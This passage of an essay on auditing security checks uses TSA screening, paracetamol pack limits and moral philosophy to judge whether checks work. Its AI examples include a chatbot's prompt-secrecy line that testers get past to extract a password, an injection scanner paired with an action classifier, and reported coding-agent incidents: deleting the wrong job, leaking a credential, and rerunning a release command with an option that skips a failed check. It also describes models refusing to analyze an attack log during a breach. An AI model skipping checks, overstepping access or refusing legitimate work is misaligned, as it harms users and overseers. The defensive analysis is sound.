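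Researchers have had a similar argument about bicycle helmets. Gamble and Walker (2016) gave 80 people either a helmet or a baseball cap to wear, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The participants then played a computer game in which they earned imaginary money by inflating a balloon and lost the money if it burst. Those in helmets took more risks. This is unusually relevant to empty checks because the helmet couldn't protect anyone from losing the money. But the experiment was small. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behavior and found that 18 gave no support to risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Some of those studies may have missed a real effect, since cautious people are more likely to wear helmets.

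Compensation strong enough to cancel a measure that works therefore looks uncommon. A smaller effect is plausible, and would be enough to make an empty check harmful. Auto mode gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Anthropic says business users who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. If their risky actions rose by the same amount, auto mode would need to cut the harm per action by 20% to keep total harm from rising. In the experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, 87% fewer than the 910 the testers let through. If the classifier caught no more than the testers did, the same rise in risky actions would mean 25% more harm.

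None of this directly tests what people do when their confidence is false. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* reports a worry, raised by the audience at one of his talks, that people reassured by theater will stay calm if the threat gets worse. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on measurement.

The clearest evidence comes from organizations that remove one protection because they are counting on another. TSA let some passengers use its faster Precheck lanes without assessing the risk they posed. It planned to compensate with additional layers of security, but Roth's inspectors found that these were "often simply not present". We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but this kind of failure doesn't depend on anyone's mood or driving habits, and an auditor can look for it in any organization's records.

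### Measurements an auditor can take

An auditor can begin by asking the people who rely on the check, before anyone sees the threat model, to complete the sentence "This check stops ... from getting ...". If four of the shop's five employees write that the secrecy line stops hackers from getting customers' addresses, he has found false assurance without attacking the system. The most important answers come from whoever approves the system's design, because that person can act on a mistaken belief.

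Establishing how often the check has changed an outcome is harder, because logs usually record only how often a check ran or blocked something. One of Anthropic's customers finds at least one classifier denial in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The evidence would be stronger if someone had examined the denials and counted how many prevented harm.

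The auditor can get a clearer answer by planting known dangerous cases and running them with and without the check. Some should come late in long sessions, where Anthropic's testers did worst. If the check misses all of n independent cases, its true success rate on such cases is probably below 3/n, or 5% after 60 misses. Even large agencies measure the effectiveness of only some of their checks. In a separate review, GAO found that TSA had effectiveness data for its checkpoints, baggage screening and explosives dogs, but not for behavior detection or air marshals.

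The auditor also needs to count how often the check wrongly blocks something. TSA's behavior officers spent an average of 13 minutes on each of the 61,000 passengers they picked out, or about 13,000 hours in total. More than 99% of those passengers were not arrested, though some may have deserved a closer look. Even an accurate check can make more wrong blocks than right ones, because most actions are safe. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of the dangerous ones but also blocks 1% of the safe ones. It makes about 9 correct blocks and 100 wrong ones. A company may gladly accept that if each dangerous command could destroy a database. An empty check has no correct blocks to make up for the wrong ones, which can be harmful, as when hosted models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack log during a break-in.

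Finally, the auditor should find out which other protection was dropped, or never built, because of the check. Design documents and meeting notes may say so directly, as in "we don't need to restrict the database account, because the prompt is secret". The auditor can also ask the developer what he would do tomorrow if the check disappeared. If the shop's developer says he would move the password out of the prompt, the auditor can ask how long ago he first thought of doing so, because the password has been within a customer's reach every day since then.

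## Deciding whether to keep, move or remove the check

When an auditor tells the shop's developer that the secrecy line doesn't protect the password, the developer may answer that the line is useful for something else. He could be right, since a check that fails against the adversary in its threat model may still prevent accidents, slow down impulsive people or help catch an intruder. But each of these is a new claim that needs its own evidence, because it is easy to invent a purpose for a check that somebody wants to keep.

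### Accidents

Many harmful actions don't involve an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its coding agents, and the published examples involve agents that were trying to help. One uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster. When a user asked another agent to cancel his job, it searched a shared cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

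If the cluster's delete command required the name of the job's owner, a hijacked agent could look it up, so the requirement would not stop an attacker. But it might well keep an agent from deleting somebody else's job by mistake, because the agent would see who owned the job when it looked up the name.

A check that can be bypassed prevents mistakes only if whoever makes the mistake would stop on discovering it. A person usually would, but an agent might not. In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to turn off a check on its own mistakes.

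The auditor can find out whether a check prevents accidents by looking at what people or agents did after it interrupted them. If they went ahead with the same action all 200 times, the check has probably prevented very little. If they did something else ten times, the auditor should work out how many of the ten abandoned actions would have done harm. The auditor should also consider how easily the user could undo a mistake. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without asking the classifier, since the user can review the changes later in version control, which keeps earlier copies.

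The secrecy line might stop the chatbot from revealing the password to a customer who asked an innocent question. That is a reason to keep the line until the developer moves the password, but not afterward.

### Small obstacles and the British limits on paracetamol

An obstacle that wouldn't stop a determined person may stop someone acting on impulse. There is unusually detailed evidence of this for paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US), a painkiller that can be fatal in overdose. Since September 1998, British law has limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Buyers can still visit several shops, so the limit looks nearly useless to an auditor who imagines someone with a plan.

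Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, calculated the trend in quarterly deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to September 1998 and extended it to the end of 2009. They counted deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, that coroners had recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. There were on average 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the trend predicted, with a plausible range of 9 to 25, which is a fall of 43%, or 765 deaths over the whole period. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising without the law on pack sizes, gave a fall of 35%.

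Other researchers doubted that the law was responsible. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) compared the fall with trends in other deaths in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*. According to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), paracetamol deaths fell from an average of 212 a year to 154, but suicides by other means were also changing, and Morgan's team found little evidence that the law had made the difference.

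Buckley and Gunnell thought this too pessimistic. The law also covered aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths counted in its favor. Doctors were prescribing safer antidepressants, and catalytic converters had made car exhaust less deadly, which could explain falls in other deaths. Gunnell later worked on Hawton's study, so the two defenses of the law aren't fully independent.

Hawton and colleagues adjusted for deaths from other drugs and for suicides in general, and their estimate hardly changed. But studies in Scotland, where the same law applied, found no effect on deaths. And when Hawton's team moved the starting date back nine months, to when manufacturers began changing the packs, the overall reduction remained but the sudden drop disappeared. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* and concluded that the limits had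 reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. The law probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 depends on projecting a trend for eleven years.

The objection about visiting several shops also overlooks where people get the tablets. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* that 77% of 127 patients at one hospital had taken only what was already in the home. Smaller packs tend to leave fewer tablets there, so the law affects how much a person already has in a crisis. The patients who had bought tablets for the purpose took about twice as many and had a stronger wish to die, which suggests that the limit is less effective for people who plan ahead.

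An obstacle of this kind can therefore work if the urge passes quickly and no substitute is readily available. A chatbot's refusal to write a threatening message might stop someone who is furious for ten minutes, even though he could write it himself. To test this, a company would have to compare how many threats people eventually send with and without the refusal. Counting the users who give up isn't enough, because some of them may have gone to another model. This argument doesn't support the secrecy line, because the customer in its threat model isn't acting on impulse.

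### A record that someone reads

A company can sometimes catch an attacker it can't stop. The secrecy line doesn't help with this, because it records nothing. But once the developer has moved the real password out of the prompt, he could leave a fake one there and have the database alert him whenever anybody tries to log in with it. Honest customers have no reason to use the fake password, so nearly every alert would be worth investigating.

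The alert protects the shop's customers only if someone acts on it in time. If a thief can copy the addresses in ten minutes and the developer reads his alerts only on Fridays, the alert may help him identify the thief or warn customers, but it comes too late to prevent the theft. An auditor can test this by staging a harmless attempt without warning the staff and timing their response. He should do this in both a busy week and a quiet one.

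Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and makes the user step in after the classifier denies three actions in a row or 20 in one session, so it doesn't rely on anyone reading a log. If no user is present, the program ends the run. Frequent false alarms would make this hard to tolerate, but in Anthropic's tests on 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 wrong denials. Wrong denials may cluster because agents often retry similar actions, but an interruption is still likely to deserve the user's attention.

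### A second layer

Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. A deletion test on a calm day would show no benefit from lifeboats, and it could also show no benefit from a filter that matters only when another filter fails.

The developer who makes this argument should name the failure he has in mind. The auditor can then cause that failure in a test system and run the deletion test again, or test the checks in groups. For instance, if the order service stopped comparing owners, the secrecy line would still not keep a customer from asking for a stranger's order.

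Two checks also have to fail separately. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that fool one filter also fool the other, 5% get past both, and the pair is only twice as good as a single filter. In general:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

The last term is the one to measure, but people tend to use B's ordinary failure rate instead. Anthropic's human testers, for example, did even worse on the planted commands that the classifier missed than on those it caught.

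Anthropic designed auto mode to keep two of its defenses from failing together. One program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like planted instructions. The other defense, a classifier, doesn't receive that text, so an attacker can't fool both with the same words. The attacker has to get the text past the scanner and then make the agent do something that looks harmless and authorized. This is a good reason to expect the two to fail separately, although Anthropic's account of the design doesn't give a figure for how often both miss the same attack.

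Adding a check can weaken a defense. The classifier blocks an action only if a quick filter flags it and a slower review agrees. The review cut wrong blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this to make the product usable. An auditor would be wrong to count the review as an extra layer of protection, because all it can do is overrule the filter and let flagged actions through.

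### Reassurance

*In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier's 2007 essay about the radio tags on newborn babies, also defends the seals on over-the-counter medicines. Manufacturers introduced them in the 1980s after some widely reported poisonings. A poisoner could put a needle through the seal, or open the package and reseal it well enough to fool a careless buyer. But people's fear of random poisoning was far greater than the danger, and the seals brought that fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier takes a similar view of the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in American airports after the September 11 attacks.

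The defense of security theater depends on people feeling less safe than they are. An auditor can check this by asking people how likely they think the harm is and comparing their answers with the measured risk. The auditor should ask customers and the people who run the system separately, because one group may overestimate the risk while the other underestimates it. Schneier thinks that security theater is usually a bad trade-off, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

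Customers never see the secrecy line, so it can't reassure them. If they were afraid to use the chatbot after the developer had built the order service's owner comparison, he could tell them about that comparison. A true explanation of a working check may calm people as well as security theater does, without giving anyone a false idea of what protects them.

### Refusing to take part

A developer might want its model to refuse a request even if the refusal changes nothing, because it doesn't want to be the one who helps. This is a moral claim, so measuring uplift can't refute it.

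Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, tells of George, a chemist with young children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the happiness they produce, would apparently have to tell George to accept.

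Williams thinks this leaves out an important idea, that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself rather than for what other people do. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, he traces the omission to consequentialism, the broader view that only the resulting state of the world matters. On that view, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. George's own convictions then become one more item in the calculation, and Williams doubts that anyone can treat them that way and keep his integrity.

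Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, gives the consequentialist reply. He takes seriously the excuse that somebody else would do it, but points out that a hired killer could use it too. He answers that an action which seems to make no difference often makes one. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each take a plate of 100 beans from one of 100 villagers. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, even if nobody could detect that share.

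Glover also looks for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may make such work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If such effects are large enough, George should refuse for ordinary consequentialist reasons. Williams is skeptical. He says people often accept implausible side effects because they lead to the respectable answer, and he thinks George is too obscure for his example to influence anyone.

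A large AI developer's rivals read its policies, and its refusal might make it easier for them to refuse too. As the example of two equally good models showed, refusals that achieve nothing individually can prevent harm together. An auditor can look for evidence of this influence, such as a rival that adopted a similar rule and cited the developer's. If none appears after a few years, the developer should stop counting this influence as a reason to refuse.

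Fairness gives another reason to refuse when other developers already refuse and lose something by doing so. Glover accepts this reason only where the person who drops out makes things harder for the rest, as when one of several men pushing a car stops. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on his paper, answers that someone who cares about fairness would object to the shirker whether or not he made things harder for the others.

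When no side effect helps, Glover judges by the consequences. He thinks a man who avoids doing wrong himself while others suffer for it cares too much about his own virtue. He also thinks we can admire the character of someone who refuses without thinking the refusal was right. Williams would say that this begs the question, since the refusal looks like squeamishness only to someone who already accepts the utilitarian view.

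Glover's reply seems strongest when the burden of refusing falls on someone else. Refusing to help a man hurt his neighbor deprives nobody of anything worth protecting, but when Hugging Face was turned away during a break-in, its staff had to look for another tool while they had an attack to investigate. An auditor can establish who bears the burden and whether the developer is consistent. A company that refuses to analyze malicious code in its chatbot but sells the same analysis to anyone through another product is still involved in that work. The developer can still refuse, but it should not count the refusal as a reduction in risk in its safety case.

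### Restating, moving or removing

By this point the auditor knows what the check does, if anything, and can make a decision in three steps.

1. **Restate the claim.** Write the threat-model sentence again with the purpose that survived testing. "This rule stops an attacker from reading the password file" might become "This rule stops the agent's reading tool from opening the password file by mistake." If the new sentence is true and worth the cost, keep the check and change its description everywhere people rely on it.
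2. **Move the check.** If the original asset still needs protection, follow it back to the last point where the adversary doesn't have it. The shop's password belongs in the order service. A filter on phone numbers belongs on the shop's server, before the reply reaches the customer's browser. For an open-weight model, the last such point is before release, when the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data.
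3. **Remove the check.** If no honest claim justifies it and there is nowhere useful to put it, delete it, after testing the remaining checks without it.

The developer can take more than one step, such as keeping a file rule to prevent accidents and putting the password somewhere the agent can't read.

A new check should be running before anyone removes the old one, unless the old one does harm. When there are many useless checks, the auditor can start with those that take people effort every day. Herley points out that the waste is less serious when most of the effort came at the beginning, as with a formal proof that nobody has to repeat. An approval prompt that interrupts 50 people ten times a day causes 500 interruptions a day for as long as it stays.

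### An audit record for the secrecy line

A short written record of the removal keeps the next developer from mistaking it for an oversight and restoring the check. The test results in this example record are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Check | Line in the system prompt telling the chatbot never to reveal its instructions |
| Owner | The shop's developer |
| Stated purpose | Keep the order database's password from customers |
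| What a customer can already do | Send any message, read every reply, try as often as he likes |
| Evidence | Testers got a fake password in 18 of 20 conversations with the line and 19 of 20 without it |
| Other purposes | May prevent accidental disclosure while the password is in the prompt; none afterward |
| Decision | Move the password to the order service, replace it with a new one, then delete the line |
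| Check that now protects customers' addresses | The order service's owner comparison: testers got 0 of 60 strangers' orders with it and 60 of 60 with it switched off |
| Events that trigger a new audit | New tool for the chatbot; new permissions for the order service; any secret added to the prompt; change of model; release of a model that makes attacks much cheaper |
| Latest date for the next audit | One year from now |

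With only 20 conversations in each group, the test can't rule out a small benefit from the line. A small benefit would hardly matter here, because a customer who succeeds nine times in ten needs only one or two conversations. The developer has to replace the password as well as move it, because somebody may already have copied it.

The triggers are the events most likely to make the record wrong. Suppose the shop gives the chatbot a tool for emailing receipts. A customer who can choose the recipient, or get a receipt for somebody else's order, may be able to get the addresses without passing the owner comparison. New permissions can also make the record wrong, even when the chatbot looks the same. If the order service becomes able to change delivery addresses, the customer might redirect a stranger's parcel, and the shop has a new asset to protect.

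A rival's release matters most for a refusal, so the record for a refusal should name the best alternative that the auditor compared the model with. Anyone can then see when a better one appears. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a refusal may need several audits in the time that the secrecy line needs one.

The owner needs to hear about these events, but he may not if another team adds the tools. The shop could add a question to its existing approval form for new tools, asking which audit records the tool affects. The yearly date is a backup in case someone forgets.

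### Why useless checks stay in place

A manager who fears blame for a later accident may not agree to delete the check, even when the record is clear. It helps if several people sign the record, including someone senior, and if it names the check that now protects the asset. The company can also remove the check for a month as a trial, agreeing in advance what result would make it restore the check. Expert opinion may not settle the argument. Herley mentions a survey in which 231 computer security experts disagreed widely about the importance of the same pieces of advice.

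Compliance rules may require a company to keep a check that nobody inside it thinks is useful. For example, a large customer may ask in a questionnaire whether the company's chatbot has instructions to keep its prompt secret, and the company could lose the contract by answering no. The honest course is to explain what replaced the instruction. If the customer still insists on it, the company may reasonably keep a one-line instruction and record its purpose as "required by contract".

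Lawsuits create similar pressure to keep a check. Schneier imagines a hospital that tells a jury, correctly, that abductions are too rare to justify tags on babies, while the other side puts a weeping mother on the stand. The tags protect the hospital from the lawsuit, even if they do little for the baby. An AI company that dropped a refusal could face a similar lawsuit after a crime. Keeping the refusal therefore benefits the company, but the record should list that benefit as legal protection so that nobody later mistakes it for protection of the public.

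Outsiders may also misread a removal. If a developer stops refusing a kind of question because every library has the answer, a newspaper may report that the company now approves of what people do with the answers. Rivals might take the change as permission to drop refusals that do prevent harm, the kind of spiral that worried Glover. Publishing the reasons, along with the related requests that the model will still refuse, should reduce this risk. If the developer still expects the signal to cause serious harm, preventing that harm is a purpose for the refusal, and the developer can test that purpose like the others.

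### When the law decides

A company must keep a check that the law requires, but people often describe a custom or a promise as a legal duty. Britain's paracetamol rules combined a legal limit on pack sizes with voluntary limits, which the government agreed with manufacturers and retailers, on how much a shop should sell in a single purchase. A shop that considered the voluntary limit pointless could stop following it, but it couldn't legally sell larger packs. The auditor should therefore ask to see the legal text and have a lawyer confirm what it requires.

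Some laws require a result, while others require a specific measure. If a law requires the shop to keep customers' addresses reasonably secure, the secrecy line doesn't satisfy it, and the shop may have to move the password. If a law requires a person to approve each of an algorithm's decisions, the company must have someone do so, even when tests show that this person approves nearly everything.

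Obeying a law that requires a check doesn't make the check effective. According to Buckley and Gunnell, a London study three years after the limits on paracetamol sales began found that 46% of overdose patients had bought tablets in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. A company under a similar duty can tell the regulator what its tests found and propose a better check. Until the law changes, the company has to keep the required check, record how little it protects, and build an effective one alongside it.
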